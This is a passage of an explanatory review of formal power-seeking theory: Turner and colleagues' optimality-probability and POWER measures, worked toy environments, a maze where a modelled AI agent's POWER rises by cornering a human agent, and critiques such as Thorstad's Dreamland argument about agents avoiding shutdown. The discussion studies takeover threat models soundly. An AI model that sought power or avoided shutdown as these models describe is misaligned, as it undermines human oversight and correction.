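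A very impatient agent looks only one step ahead, to candy and wait, which are equally likely to have the higher reward, so the probability that going to wait is optimal approaches 1/2. A very patient agent cares almost entirely about where it ends up. Candy, chocolate and hug are equally likely to be the best of the three, and two of them are reached through wait, so the probability approaches 2/3. These limits hold whenever the rewards are independent draws from the same continuous distribution, but the straight line between them is specific to uniform rewards.

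The discount rate has to approach 0 without reaching it. At exactly 0, rewards after the start don't count, so every policy ties and both moves are optimal with probability 1. Turner and colleagues avoid this by defining the values at discount rates of 0 and 1 as limits.

### A position in tic-tac-toe

The argument about patient agents extends to any environment in which the agent ends up in one of several final states and stays there. If there are n such states with independent rewards from the same continuous distribution, each has the highest reward with probability 1/n. If a move leads to k of these states and no other move leads to them, its optimality probability is close to k/n when γ is close to 1.

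Turner applies this reasoning to a game of tic-tac-toe in which the agent plays O. A fixed opponent replies automatically, so its moves are part of the environment. When the game ends, the agent stays at the final board forever. Every board has its own random reward, instead of the usual reward for winning, so the board with the highest reward may be one on which the agent has lost.

In the position he considers, all but one of the available moves lead directly to the end of the game, and the remaining move keeps five other final boards within reach. For a patient agent, that move is optimal for 50% of objectives and each game-ending move for 10%. These percentages imply five game-ending moves and ten final boards. With six squares open, O has only one mark and cannot yet complete a line, so the game can end only if the opponent completes one, and the move that prolongs the game must be the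 one that blocks that line.

A competent player would also block, but to avoid losing. Under random objectives, blocking is optimal more often than other moves because half of the final boards can be reached after it. This advantage disappears for an agent with γ near 0, which compares only the six positions it could be in after its move and the opponent's reply, so each move is optimal with probability 1/6.

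Both results treat each final board as a separate state with its own reward, and dividing outcomes into states differently could change the numbers.

### Changing the distribution

The calculation for the waiting environment used one distribution, which Turner and colleagues describe as the one with maximum entropy. Roughly, using it involves assuming as little as possible about the rewards except that they lie between 0 and 1. But the definition allows any distribution, including one that puts all its weight on a single reward function. If that function gives candy 0.6, chocolate 0.9, a hug 0.3 and waiting 0, then at γ = 0.9 waiting has an optimality probability of 1. Swapping the rewards for candy and chocolate makes the probability 0. A distribution that mixes the two functions can give any probability in between, depending on the weight on each.

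Less contrived distributions also give different results. In the first five rows of the table, the rewards for candy, chocolate and hug are each drawn at random from 0 to 1.

| How the rewards vary | γ near 0 | γ = 0.9 | γ near 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four uniform and independent | 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.67 |
| As above, but waiting always worth 0 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.67 |
| All four independent, with high rewards more common | 0.50 | 0.64 | 0.67 |
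| Uniform, but chocolate and hug always worth the same | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Uniform, but chocolate and hug always add up to 1 | 0.50 | 0.73 | 0.75 |
| Only candy 0.6, chocolate 0.9, hug 0.3, waiting 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Only candy 0.9, chocolate 0.6, hug 0.3, waiting 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The second row matches the earlier practice of giving waiting no reward, and its formula is 2γ/3. At γ = 0.9, waiting was best in four of the six ways of assigning 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, or 67%, while the uniform draws give 60%. The hand-picked rewards are far enough apart that a one-step delay doesn't change which action is best. Uniform draws sometimes make chocolate only slightly better than candy, and an agent with γ = 0.9 then takes the candy. When waiting gives no reward, it is more likely than not to be optimal only if γ is above 3/4.

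The fourth and fifth rows are the most informative because they change only the relation between the chocolate and hug rewards, and each reward taken alone is still uniformly distributed. If every agent values the two equally, being able to choose between them adds nothing, so waiting has no advantage at any discount rate. If an agent that dislikes one always likes the other, waiting guarantees access to a reward of at least 0.5, and the probability that waiting is optimal rises to 1/2 + γ/4. This probability therefore depends partly on the assumed relation between rewards for different outcomes, not just on the number of outcomes.

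The assumption that every state's reward is drawn independently from the same distribution rules out cases in which only candy ever has reward, which would make the result trivial. Turner does not expect realistic tasks to satisfy it and presents it as a starting point for the theory. Later versions of the theorems compare the different ways of permuting rewards among states, so they don't require choosing one distribution.

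### A case where fewer choices win

In the waiting environment, the move that leaves more choices open is at least as likely to be optimal as the other move under every independent, identical and continuous distribution in the table. Turner and colleagues built a six-state environment to show that this does not hold in general. From state 1, the agent can go to state 2 and stay there, or go to state 3. From state 3 it must continue to state 4, where it chooses between states 5 and 6 and can stay in the one it picks. Only the move to state 3 leaves a further choice.

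The rewards are independent, and each is at or below x with probability x², written F(x) = x². High rewards are therefore common: only a quarter of draws fall below 0.5. The discount rate is 0.12, so the agent is very impatient. After the same rescaling as before, going to state 2 is optimal when its reward is at least

Y = 0.88 × (reward of 3) + 0.1056 × (reward of 4) + 0.0144 × (the larger of the rewards of 5 and 6)

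For these inputs, going to state 2 is optimal with a probability of about 51%. Turner and colleagues mistakenly report about 91%. The reward of state 2 falls below a number y with probability y², so the probability that going there is optimal is 1 minus the average of Y². With the weights above, the average of Y² is 0.491, so the probability is 0.509.

No other discount rate would give 91% either. Each reward averages 2/3, and the chance to pick the better of states 5 and 6 can only raise the average of Y. The average of Y² is at least the square of the average of Y, so it is at least 4/9. The probability that going to state 2 is optimal is therefore at most 5/9, or about 56%.

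A probability of 51% is still enough for a counterexample, because the path with fewer later choices is optimal more often than not. With uniform rewards and the same discount rate, that probability is 1/2 − γ²/6, or 49.8%. Changing only the shape of the reward distribution therefore reverses which path is more likely to be optimal. Turner and colleagues conclude from this that a diagram of the environment is not always enough to tell which action is more likely to be optimal.

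The reversal happens because state 2 repeats a single reward, while the other path gives an average of several rewards. Under F(x) = x², most rewards are high but a few are very low, which pulls the mean down to about 0.67, below the median of about 0.71. A single draw therefore beats the mean more than half the time. Averaging several draws gives a result closer to the mean, because one low reward can pull down an otherwise high average. If low rewards were common and high ones rare, averaging would favour the longer path.

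The choice between states 5 and 6 has the opposite effect, but its weight is only 1.44% at γ = 0.12. The choice matters more as the agent becomes more patient. Above a discount rate of about 0.43, going to state 3 is optimal more often, and near 1 it is optimal for two thirds of reward functions.

In a later version of the paper, Turner and colleagues give a counterexample with uniform rewards and a patient agent. The action that leads to the position with more POWER is optimal with probability 1/3, and the other action is optimal with probability 2/3.

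### Reporting an optimality probability

The statement "waiting is optimal for 65% of objectives" leaves out too much to be true or false. A full version would be "in the waiting environment, at the start, with γ = 0.9 and the rewards of all states drawn independently and uniformly from 0 to 1, waiting is optimal with probability 0.65, and ties have probability zero."

The environment has to include everything the agent cannot choose, such as the opponent's replies in tic-tac-toe. The state matters because the same objectives can favour different actions at different points. At wait, chocolate is optimal with probability 1/2 whatever the discount rate, but at the start, with γ = 0.9, chocolate is the best destination with probability only 0.325. The distribution has to cover the rewards of all the states jointly, since listing each reward's range separately would not distinguish 0.50 from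 0.73 in the table. If the distribution allows ties, the writer also has to say whether a tie counts for both actions, for neither, or for each in part.

Turner and colleagues specified the environment, starting state, discount rate and distribution for the 91% figure. The distribution is continuous, so the two paths tie with probability zero. With these details, a reader can redo the calculation and find that the correct figure is 51%. Nobody could have found the error from the percentage alone.

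## Computing how much a position helps on average

Optimality probability doesn't measure how much an agent would lose by making a second-best move. The alternative is to score each position by how well an agent can do from it, averaged over the objectives the agent might have. Turner (2019) introduced a measure of this kind in *Optimal Farsighted Agents Tend to Seek Power*, the first version of the paper on optimal policies. He takes power to be the ability to accomplish goals in general. Money gives people power in this sense because it helps with many goals. Physical restraint takes power away, and a deactivated agent has none.

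Some philosophers likewise treat power as a capacity, which a person can have without using it. In an interview on AXRP, a podcast about research on AI risk, Turner pointed out that the French word *pouvoir* is both the noun "power" and the verb "to be able". He writes the name of his formal measure in capitals, as POWER, to distinguish it from the everyday word.

### From average optimal value to POWER

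The *optimal value* of a state *s*, written V*(s, γ), is the most discounted reward that an agent with reward function *R* can collect from *s* onwards. Averaging it over reward functions drawn from a distribution *D* gives the *average optimal value*. Suppose that all the rewards in the waiting environment are independent and uniform between 0 and 1. A single reward then averages 1/2, and the better of chocolate and hug averages 2/3, so the average optimal values are:

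candy: 1/2 × 1/(1 − γ)

wait: 1/2 + 2/3 × γ/(1 − γ)

At γ = 0.9 these come to 5 and 6.5. The ranking is sensible, but Turner identifies two defects in the measure.

One problem is that average optimal value includes the reward of the agent's current state, which the agent can't avoid. This is harmless when every state's reward has the same distribution, because it adds the same amount to each state's value on average, but it matters for other distributions. Suppose a corridor always has a reward of 1 and leads only to chocolate, while the wait state always has a reward of 0. For any γ below 6/7, the corridor has the higher average optimal value, even though only an agent at wait still has a choice to make.

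The other defect is that the totals grow without limit as γ approaches 1. At γ = 0.99, candy scores 50 and wait scores 66.5. At γ = 0.999, they score 500 and 666.5. An agent that counts the whole future equally would get an infinite score at every position.

Turner removes the first defect by subtracting the present reward R(s), and the second by rescaling what remains:

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

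E is the average over reward functions drawn from *D*. After the subtraction, rewards from the next step onward have weights γ, γ², and so on, which add up to γ/(1 − γ). Multiplying by (1 − γ)/γ makes the weights add up to 1. POWER is therefore the best weighted average of future rewards that the agent can get for each objective, averaged over objectives. If all rewards lie between 0 and 1, so does POWER. The formula divides by zero at γ = 0 and gives no usable value at γ = 1, so the values there are limits.

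### POWER in the waiting environment

An agent at candy gets the same random reward forever, so candy has a POWER of 1/2, as do chocolate and hug. An agent at wait can take the better of two such rewards from the next step onwards, so wait has a POWER of 2/3. These values hold at every discount rate.

The start takes a little more work. As before, the agent compares C, the reward of candy, with Y = (1 − γ)W + γM, where W is the reward of wait and M the better of chocolate and hug. It gets whichever is larger. For a fixed value y of Y, the larger of C and y averages (1 + y²)/2, and the average of Y² is 1/3 + γ²/6. Therefore

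POWER(start, γ) = 2/3 + γ²/12

This average rises from 2/3 when γ is near 0 to 3/4 when γ is near 1, and is 0.734 at γ = 0.9. A very impatient agent gets the larger of two randomly drawn rewards, one for candy and one for wait, while a very patient agent gets the largest of three, one for each place where it could end up.

When rewards are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, the highest of n rewards averages n/(n + 1). Turner proves that POWER is lowest when an agent has only one course available, and highest when it can reach every state in one step and stay there. With five states, the maximum is therefore 5/6. The start state has less POWER than this because the agent can never return to it and cannot stay in the wait state.

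These figures depend on the distribution as well as the environment. If every agent values chocolate and a hug equally, wait has a POWER of 1/2, the same as candy. If the two rewards always add up to 1, wait has a POWER of 3/4. If the distribution puts all its weight on one reward function that assigns 0.9 to candy, 0.6 to chocolate and 0.3 to a hug, candy has a POWER of 0.9 and wait has 0.6.

### Actions that seek POWER

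An action *seeks POWER* compared with another action if it leads to a state with more POWER, or more on average when the outcome involves chance. With uniform rewards, waiting seeks POWER compared with taking candy, because waiting leads to a POWER of 2/3 and taking candy leads to 1/2. If pressing a button sent the agent to wait or candy with equal probability, the expected POWER would be 7/12, so pressing it would seek POWER compared with taking candy but not compared with waiting.

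The definition only compares the available actions with each other, so an agent can take the most POWER-seeking one and still lose POWER. At γ = 0.9, the start has a POWER of 0.734, more than either of the states it leads to. An agent that waits drops to 0.667, and then to 0.5 when it takes chocolate or a hug. It has traded freedom of choice for something it wants.

"Seek" is also misleading if it suggests a motive. An agent that wants a hug moves to the wait state because the only route to the hug goes through it. This action is POWER-seeking by definition, but the agent may have no representation of POWER and no interest in the chocolate it could have had.

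### How patience changes the ranking

Candy never has more POWER than wait when rewards are independent and uniform. Other pairs of states can change places as the discount rate changes. Turner compares a state like wait, which offers two lasting options at the next step, with one that offers three lasting options after a delay. Call the second state a queue. From there the agent must first move to a counter, and at the counter it can choose any of three treats to keep. The counter has a POWER of 3/4, so the queue has

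(1 − γ) × 1/2 + γ × 3/4 = 1/2 + γ/4

The queue has more POWER than wait when γ is above 2/3. At γ = 0.5, the queue's POWER is 0.625 and wait's is 0.667. At γ = 0.9, the queue's POWER rises to 0.725. A longer queue needs a higher γ to have more POWER than wait, because with ℓ forced steps before the counter, γ^ℓ replaces γ in the formula. At γ = 0.9, the queue has more POWER than wait with up to three forced steps, but less with four.

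Turner also observed that the queue seems to overtake wait at a lower discount rate when rewards have positive skew, which roughly means that most are low and a few are high. For independent rewards from the same distribution, the queue overtakes wait at exactly γ = 2/(3 + τ), where τ is the L-skewness, a standard measure of asymmetry that is 0 for the uniform distribution. If each reward is the square of a uniform draw, τ is 0.2 and the threshold falls from 0.667 to 0.625, because a third option is worth more when good ones are rare.

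### When the two measures disagree

In the waiting environment with independent uniform rewards, POWER and optimality probability both favour waiting. Turner's early results seemed to show that optimal agents generally head for states with more POWER, but Rohin Shah and Vanessa Kosoy found a mistake in this interpretation. Turner's correction, *Clarifying Power-Seeking and Instrumental Convergence* (TurnTrout, 2019), describes a school-leaver with three possible careers. College leads to a choice of two, and trade school leads to the third. The school-leaver can go to college after trade school, but not to trade school after college.

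Trade school therefore gives access to all three careers and has more POWER than college. But if every way of valuing the careers is equally likely, college is the best first step two thirds of the time, because most people want a career that college leads to and would take longer to reach it through trade school.

Adding one arrow to the waiting environment, from candy to wait, gives it the same structure. An agent that takes candy can now keep it or move on to wait. These are the same two states the start leads to, so candy has the same POWER as the start, 2/3 + γ²/12. For a patient agent this is close to 3/4, while the POWER of wait is still 2/3.

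The new arrow does not affect which first move is best. If an agent would rather be at candy than on its way to chocolate or a hug, it should take candy and stay there. Otherwise it should go to wait immediately. Waiting is therefore still optimal with probability 1/2 + γ/6, or about 2/3 for a patient agent. Turner and colleagues' counterexample with uniform rewards has the same limiting figures. The action that is optimal less often leads to a POWER of 3/4, and the other leads to 2/3. In the waiting environment with the extra arrow, the two measures disagree at every discount rate strictly between 0 and 1.

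The table shows why, using the six ways of assigning rewards of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3 to candy, chocolate and the hug. Waiting has a reward of 0, and γ is 0.9. The middle columns give the best weighted average of future rewards from each state. POWER averages this quantity over objectives.

| Reward for candy | Number of cases | Best from candy | Best from wait | Best first move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
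| 0.9 | 2 | 0.90 | 0.60 | candy |
| 0.6 | 2 | 0.81 | 0.90 | wait |
| 0.3 | 2 | 0.81 | 0.90 | wait |
| Average over all six | | 0.84 | 0.80 | |

Being at wait is better than being at candy in four of the six cases, but only by 0.09, because an agent at candy can still reach chocolate or the hug one step later. In the other two cases, being at candy is better by 0.30, because an agent at wait can never go back.

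A sports season can turn out the same way. A player who scores 10, 10 and 0 in three tournaments may win two of them, while a rival who scores 9 every time wins only one but has the higher average. Turner and colleagues describe this as the difference between a median and a mean. Optimality probability depends on which option is better for the typical objective, while POWER depends on the average size of the rewards.

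The gap can be much wider than in the school example. On AXRP, Turner imagined an agent that can teleport anywhere on Earth except one place, and can spend a step upgrading its teleporter to reach that place too. If there are 1,001 places with independent uniform rewards, and the agent is very patient, the upgrade raises its POWER from 1000/1001 to 1001/1002 but is optimal for only one objective in 1,001. Knowing that an action is POWER-seeking therefore puts no useful lower limit on how often it is optimal. The label "POWER-seeking" also doesn't indicate the size of the increase, which in this case is only about one part in a million.

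Turner's original theorem was correct, but it concerned a different quantity. One can divide the POWER of the *start* among the courses of action available there by crediting each objective's best value to the course that achieves it. For a patient agent in the waiting environment, candy, chocolate and hug contribute 1/4 each, so the two courses that go through wait together contribute 1/2. In a comment on the TurnTrout post, Shah explains that if one set of paths contributes 2K times as much as another, the first must be optimal at least K times as often. The factor of 2 appears because, with uniform rewards, a path's average reward when it is optimal can be anywhere from 1/2 to 1.

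These contributions describe what an agent can achieve from the start, so they do not change when candy gains its exit. The exit changes only what an agent can achieve once it is at candy. Turner acknowledged that the theorem is also of limited use for prediction, because calculating a path's contribution already requires knowing when that path is optimal.

An agent that learns its rewards only after its first step should move to the position with more POWER. With the extra arrow and γ = 0.9, it can expect a weighted average reward of 0.711 if it goes to candy and 0.650 if it goes to wait, so it should take the detour. Kosoy suggested a related advantage in the comments: a position with paths to most other places may still be useful if the agent's map turns out to be wrong. Turner agreed that gaining power is a good rule of thumb for an agent that can plan only a few steps ahead. His theorems,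 however, are about agents that know their reward function and find the best policy for it.

### Agents that cannot find the best policy

That assumption can make POWER unrealistically high. Some sequence of choices would lead you to buy the winning lottery ticket, but it would be odd to say you have the power to win the lottery. In the later version of the paper, Turner and colleagues therefore define a second kind of POWER, which replaces the optimal policy for each objective with the policy a particular agent would follow.

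The example has 10 to the power of 10¹⁰ actions. At the first state, half of them lead left and half lead right. On the left, half lead to one final state and half to another. On the right, one action leads to a third final state, one leads to a fourth, and all the rest lead to a fifth. An agent that explores at random will soon learn to reach the two final states on the left and the fifth state, but it will almost certainly never find the actions that lead to the third and fourth.

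With independent uniform rewards and a patient agent, ordinary and adjusted POWER rank the moves in opposite orders. Ordinary POWER is 2/3 on the left and 3/4 on the right. The agent that has not found the special actions can deliberately bring about only one outcome on the right, so its adjusted POWER is 1/2 there and still 2/3 on the left.

In this example, the adjusted measure increases as the agent learns, just as it does when the agent moves to a better position. At the first state, it is 1/2 when the agent acts at random, 3/4 when it can reach three of the final states, and 5/6 when it can reach all five.

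### Comparison with empowerment

*Empowerment* is a measure of control from information theory that does not use rewards. It is the greatest amount of information that an agent's actions can carry into what the agent observes n steps later. In a deterministic environment, where each action has only one possible result in a given state, empowerment in bits is the base-2 logarithm of the number of different observations the agent can reach in n steps. In the original waiting environment, if each state looks different, candy has an empowerment of 0 bits and wait has 1 bit. The start has 1 bit for n = 1 and about 1.58 bits for any larger n, when the agent can reach three observations.

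Turner and colleagues object that the choice of n is arbitrary and unrelated to the agent's discount rate. In some environments, empowerment never converges as n grows. For example, an agent might have to alternate between a hall and either of two rooms. Starting from the hall, it can be in either room after an odd number of steps but only in the hall after an even number, so the hall's empowerment alternates between 1 bit and 0. The hall's POWER, however, approaches 7/12 as γ approaches 1, because a patient agent spends half its time in the hall and half in the better room.

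Their other objection is that empowerment measures options at a single future moment, so it can miss choices about the whole path. Suppose an agent picks one of two snacks and then one of two permanent homes. In a restricted version, each snack leads to a different home, while in a free version the agent can combine any snack with either home. Both versions offer two possible states at every step after the start, so empowerment is 1 bit in each. With uniform rewards and γ = 0.5, POWER at the start is about 0.617 in the restricted version and 0.667 in the free version. It is higher in the free version because the agent can choose the best snack and the best home separately.

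Turner and colleagues acknowledge that counting whole paths instead of single moments could repair empowerment, which would then be 1 bit in the restricted version and 2 in the free one. Empowerment also has the advantage that it can be calculated without choosing a distribution of rewards. But because it doesn't depend on rewards, it gives "wait" 1 bit even when every agent values chocolate and a hug equally, so that the choice between them is worth nothing.

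### POWER in mazes

Edouard Harris and Simon Suo calculated POWER in environments too large to work out by hand. Their post *Instrumental convergence: scale and physical interactions* (2022) uses a maze with 31 open cells on a seven-by-seven grid, and independent uniform rewards. For a single agent with γ = 0.01, POWER is highest at junctions, which agrees with the formula for the best of n draws. If a very impatient agent can also stay put, its POWER is about 2/3 at a dead end, 3/4 in a corridor and 4/5 at a three-way junction. For a far-sighted agent, POWER is highest near the centre of the maze, because the other cells are close.

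Harris and Suo then added a second agent. The first, H, stands for a human and learns the best policy for each of many reward functions while its surroundings stay fixed. The second, A, stands for a powerful AI system and learns the best response to each of H's policies. H does not adapt to A, so H's POWER is the average value of policies that were optimal before A was added.

The two agents can occupy 31 × 31 = 961 combinations of positions, and each combination has its own reward for each agent. H can therefore gain or lose when A moves, even if neither can block the other. In one comparison at γ = 0.1, H's POWER in the same cell is 0.680 when A is in a corridor and 0.653 when A is at a junction. Across all the combinations, the two agents' POWER values have a correlation of −0.54, although their rewards are independent.

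Harris and Suo describe this as misalignment of instrumental goals by default. The calculation shows that, in this maze, positions that are good for A tend to be bad for H. Showing that the agents would compete for those positions would also require checking which moves are optimal, since an agent may have no reason to go where its POWER is highest. The result depends on giving H preferences about where A stands, and on letting A adapt to H but not H to A.

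A rule against sharing a cell weakened the negative correlation from −0.54 to −0.45 for short-sighted agents (γ = 0.1) and strengthened it from −0.32 to −0.45 for far-sighted ones (γ = 0.99). It weakened at γ = 0.1 because both agents have less POWER when they are next to each other and in each other's way. At γ = 0.99, A's POWER is highest when H is inside a dead-end corridor in one corner of the maze and A is close enough to block the exit. As Harris and Suo raised γ, this advantage appeared fairly abruptly, somewhere above 0.9.

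## Deciding which states and objectives to count

Every probability worked out so far treats candy as a single state. Suppose instead that candy comes in k flavours. From the start, the agent can take any flavour directly and then keeps it forever, while waiting still leads to chocolate or a hug. The agent can now end up in k + 2 places. For a very patient agent, the rule that gave the tic-tac-toe percentages now gives

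P(taking candy is optimal) = k/(k + 2)

With one flavour the probability is 1/3, as before. It rises to 1/2 with two flavours and to 4/5 with eight. The share of objectives for which waiting is best therefore falls from two thirds to one fifth, even though chocolate, the hug and the delay stay the same.

Candy is even more likely to be optimal for less patient agents. With two flavours of candy and uniform rewards for every state, including wait, candy is optimal with probability 2/3 − γ²/6, which is more than half whenever the discount rate γ is below 1. For a patient agent, splitting all the final states equally doesn't change the original probability that waiting is optimal. If candy, chocolate and hugs each come in eight kinds, 16 of the 24 final states lie beyond wait, and waiting is again optimal with probability 2/3.

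The number of flavours matters only if agents care which one they get. Suppose that a fraction q of objectives give each flavour its own independent reward, and the rest give all flavours the same reward. The probability that candy is optimal is then

q × k/(k + 2) + (1 − q)/3

With eight flavours and q = 0.1, the probability of choosing candy is 0.38. Even with unlimited flavours, it cannot exceed 1/3 + 2q/3, so candy is the majority choice only if more than a quarter of objectives distinguish between flavours. If preferences between flavours are slight, with every flavour's reward within 0.01 of a shared, uniformly distributed value, the probability is at most 0.01 above 1/3, however many flavours there are.

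### Dreamland

Thorstad uses this kind of splitting against the theorems of Turner and colleagues. To compare two options, they take a reward function, reassign its rewards among the states in every possible way, and count how many versions favour each option. The full set of versions is the reward function's *orbit*. In one of their examples, an agent can enter a room on the left or the right, or shut down permanently. The rooms have several states to move between, while shutdown is a single state with no exit. In every orbit, at least as many versions favour the right-hand room as favour shutting down.

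Thorstad's Dreamland problem changes only the shutdown state, replacing it with a large network of states. Each state stands for some harmless process inside the machine, such as counting sheep. The agent can get from any of these states to any other in one step but can never leave the network. A large enough network contains a relabelled copy of everything the agent could do in either room. Swapping the rewards of a room's states with those of their copies turns a version that favours the room into one that favours Dreamland. In every orbit, at least as many versions therefore favour entering Dreamland as favour entering that room.

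Thorstad thinks this leaves defenders of the theorems with two options. They can accept that most agents would enter Dreamland, but then the danger has an easy fix, because designers can teach their systems about Dreamland. Or they can say a sophisticated agent would realise that the dream states are similar and value them about equally. Thorstad has some sympathy for the second answer. But if a large network can be worth no more to an agent than a single shutdown state, then shutdown being a single state is not much evidence that agents will avoid it.

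Counting permutations cannot express the second answer, as the candy example shows. An agent values each of eight flavours at 0.6, chocolate at 0.9 and a hug at 0.3. It does not care which flavour it gets, and if it is patient it waits for chocolate. These ten rewards can be assigned to the ten final states in 90 different ways. A patient agent would wait in only 18 of them, because in the other 72 one of the eight flavours is worth 0.9. Most permutations therefore do not preserve the original agent's indifference between flavours.

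The first answer is less of a practical fix than it looks. An agent would enter Dreamland for a particular dream state only if its objective ranked that state above everything outside. A designer can add any number of dream states, but an agent that wants to make paperclips will still find no paperclips there. This does support Thorstad's main point, because we learn little from the number of states until we know which of them the agent's objective distinguishes.

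### Where the list of states comes from

Turner had already answered a simpler version of this objection. Commenters on his work had said that a state drawn as one dot might be a million similar states, so the theorems depended on a subjective choice about how to model the world. Turner replied that the agent's design and the way the world works together determine the model. Engineers choose the agent's inputs, such as camera images or game screens, and what its outputs control. The world then determines which inputs follow which outputs.

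Turner's example is the video game Pac-Man, in which ghosts chase the player. If a ghost catches the player, the game enters a "game over" state. Someone could suggest that this state is really an enormous number of different states (five googolplex). Turner says this is a checkable claim about the agent's inputs, and it is false for the usual game. If it were true, he agrees that optimal policies would tend to make the player die immediately, because dying would lead to so many possible end states.

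This is a good answer to someone who only redescribes an environment, but it does not answer Thorstad, who imagines engineers building one with more states. In that case, Turner's reasoning leads to Thorstad's first option.

One commenter objected that the choice of inputs is subjective. A designer could give a Pac-Man agent just three states: the starting position, caught by the ghost, and living happily ever after. Survival would then lead to no more final states than death. The commenter expected designers to avoid such extremes, since too few states make an agent incompetent and too many make it unwieldy. The commenter thought the same actions would probably count as power-seeking across the reasonable designs in between. Turner answered that he did not need a single correct design. To predict what future systems will do, an observer can combine beliefs about which designs engineers will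 use with beliefs about the objectives that go with each design. This makes the prediction empirical, but much harder than counting final states in a diagram.

Chess offers some evidence that counting can work when the states come from the rules of a game. Another commenter described an experiment with a chess program that scored positions at random. Versions that searched further ahead still beat those that searched less far. They tended to choose moves that left them more possible moves later, because a branch with more positions is more likely to contain the highest random score. Having more possible moves also helps a player win. But if somebody had split each lost position into a million variants with separate scores, the same program could have favored moves that led to defeat.

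### Permuted objectives and actual agents

Thorstad argues that, even with an agreed list of states, we cannot infer how a given agent will behave from facts about permuted objectives. He calls such facts "motivationally inert". In the example with two rooms, he imagines an agent that assigns a reward of 3 to shutdown, 0 to the start and to the entrance of each room, 2 to each of the other two states on the left, and 1 to each of the other two on the right. This agent prefers to shut down. Swapping the 3 with a 1 from the right-hand room produces an agent that goes right if it is patient, and swapping it with a 2 from the left-hand room produces one that goes left.

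There are 1,680 distinct ways to distribute those eight numbers. For a very patient agent, shutdown is the only best choice in 321 of them and ties for best in 149. In the other 1,210, or 72%, another choice is better, so the agent avoids shutdown. But the agent Thorstad described has only one of these objectives, and it shuts down.

The count could still matter if the agent got that objective by luck, because a slightly different design or training environment might have given it one of the other 1,679. Thorstad considers this the most natural reading of the argument but doubts that it holds for agents that can learn values. He compares it with his own choice between helping an old lady across the street, which he values at 1, and robbing her, which he values at −100. Swapping the numbers gives the values of somebody who enjoys robbery, but it does not follow that he could easily have turned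 out that way. Adding blackmail at −150 and murder at −500 produces 24 permutations, and helping comes out best in only six, but adding crimes to the list does not make him any more likely to have become a criminal.

Turner and colleagues anticipate part of this in a footnote, noting that their count weights every member of an orbit equally, although people may be more likely to specify some members than others. They treat the count as a default for an observer with no other information about the objective. Thorstad in effect replies that we do have other information. In his 2024 working paper, he adds that we want to know what will happen given the choices human designers will make. A model that assumes nothing about designers shows at most that they should exercise some judgement.

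The six ways of assigning 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3 in the waiting environment show how much such information can matter. Suppose that designers want an agent that takes candy, and that they make each of the two assignments that favour candy w times as likely as each of the four that favour waiting. The probability that candy is best is then 2w/(2w + 4), or w/(w + 2). This is the formula for splitting candy into k flavours, with w in place of k, so making the candy-favouring assignments eight times as likely has the same effect as adding seven flavours.

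A default that is so easily overridden is weak evidence about carefully trained systems. But Thorstad's comparison holds only if artificial agents acquire decent values about as reliably as people do. Whether they do depends on how training works, and his permutation argument does not settle that question.

### Objectives about whole histories

The objectives so far assign a reward to each state. An objective could instead assign a value to each entire sequence of events. The choice between these two kinds of objective can determine whether agents have any general reason to keep their options open.

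Suppose the agent in the original waiting environment, with one flavour of candy, presses a button twice. As in the faulty sensor example, the first press chooses candy (left) or waiting (right). After waiting, the second press chooses chocolate (left) or the hug (right). At candy, both buttons leave the agent where it is. The agent can therefore pass through three sequences of states: candy then candy, wait then chocolate, or wait then hug. If each sequence gets an independent value from the same continuous distribution, waiting is optimal with probability 2/3.

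Now suppose the objective also depends on which buttons the agent presses. There are four histories: left-left, left-right, right-left and right-right. The first two both end in candy, but the objective can value them differently. Two histories begin with candy and two with waiting, so each first move is optimal with probability 1/2. Counting permutations gives the same result, because swapping the values of the left-first and right-first histories turns every objective that favours candy into one that favours waiting, and vice versa.

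The difference grows with time if waiting keeps more options open. Suppose an agent that has waited can switch between chocolate and the hug at every later press, while an agent at candy must stay there. The table gives the results for ten presses. In its first row, objectives depend on long-run average reward, so the agent does best by settling in one state.

| What the objective values | Possibilities after candy | Possibilities after waiting | Waiting is optimal |
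|---|---|---|---|
| The state where the agent settles | 1 | 2 | 67% |
| The sequence of states | 1 | 512 | 99.8% |
| The sequence of states and button presses | 512 | 512 | 50% |

The environment is the same in all three rows. Turner found the same pattern in a more general setting. The tendency to preserve options was moderate for objectives about states, very strong for objectives about sequences of observations, and absent for objectives that also covered the agent's actions. He compared optimal behaviour for a typical objective of this last kind to random twitching.

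The commenter Ofer had challenged Turner's measures with a related construction. It adds to any environment a log that records each action the agent takes and affects nothing else. Since the log is part of the state, two different sequences of actions can never lead to the same state. If the agent always has the same number of actions, and rewards are independent and identically distributed, every state then has the same POWER. Ofer found it absurd that adding a passive record could make instrumental convergence disappear.

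Turner accepted the calculation but not the conclusion. If the original reward functions carry over to the new environment, they do not depend on the log and favour the same actions as before. The tendency disappears only when the count includes all the new objectives that depend on the log. In the example with two presses, waiting has a probability of 2/3 under objectives that do not depend on the buttons, and 1/2 under the full set. Turner also thought the log unrealistic, because it would keep recording the agent's choices even after the agent was destroyed. Ofer pointed out that some worlds contain such a record without anyone adding one. If the laws of a world are reversible, a complete description of the present is enough to work out the agent's past actions, except where two actions would have had identical effects.

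Ofer and Turner agreed about most of the mathematics but disagreed about whether a claim about "most objectives" should cover objectives that nobody is likely to have, such as wanting the third button press to be a left. Ofer suggested weighting each objective by the chance of encountering an AI system that pursues it, with more weight on objectives with short descriptions. Turner was not sure this would help, because an objective such as "begin by pressing left three times" also has a short description.

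Weighting by simplicity can also cancel out a large majority of objectives. In the usual scheme, each extra bit of description halves an objective's weight. Suppose one objective favours candy and 512 permuted versions of it favour waiting. Specifying one of the 512 permutations can take nine extra bits, which divides each version's weight by 512, so together the versions might weigh no more than the original. One commenter argued that a simplicity weighting would leave Turner's results largely intact because a permutation adds little to an objective's description. The commenter later withdrew the argument but still expected similar results in practice.

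In some cases there may be no majority under any reasonable weighting. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, argues that in many situations no suitable notion of power ranks an agent's options, so knowing that power is a convergent goal would not help predict what the agent will choose.

### Objectives that draw on resources

A different approach is to state a condition on objectives and prove what follows for every objective that meets it. *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) does this for gathering resources. In its model, the universe consists of separate regions, each in some state. At every step the agent divides its resources among the regions and takes an action in each. The resources it allocates to a region determine which actions it can take there, and actions can use up resources or produce new ones. Resources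 can include energy, matter and technologies that make further actions possible. The agent has a utility function for each region and chooses a strategy that maximizes the sum of the utilities of the regions' final states.

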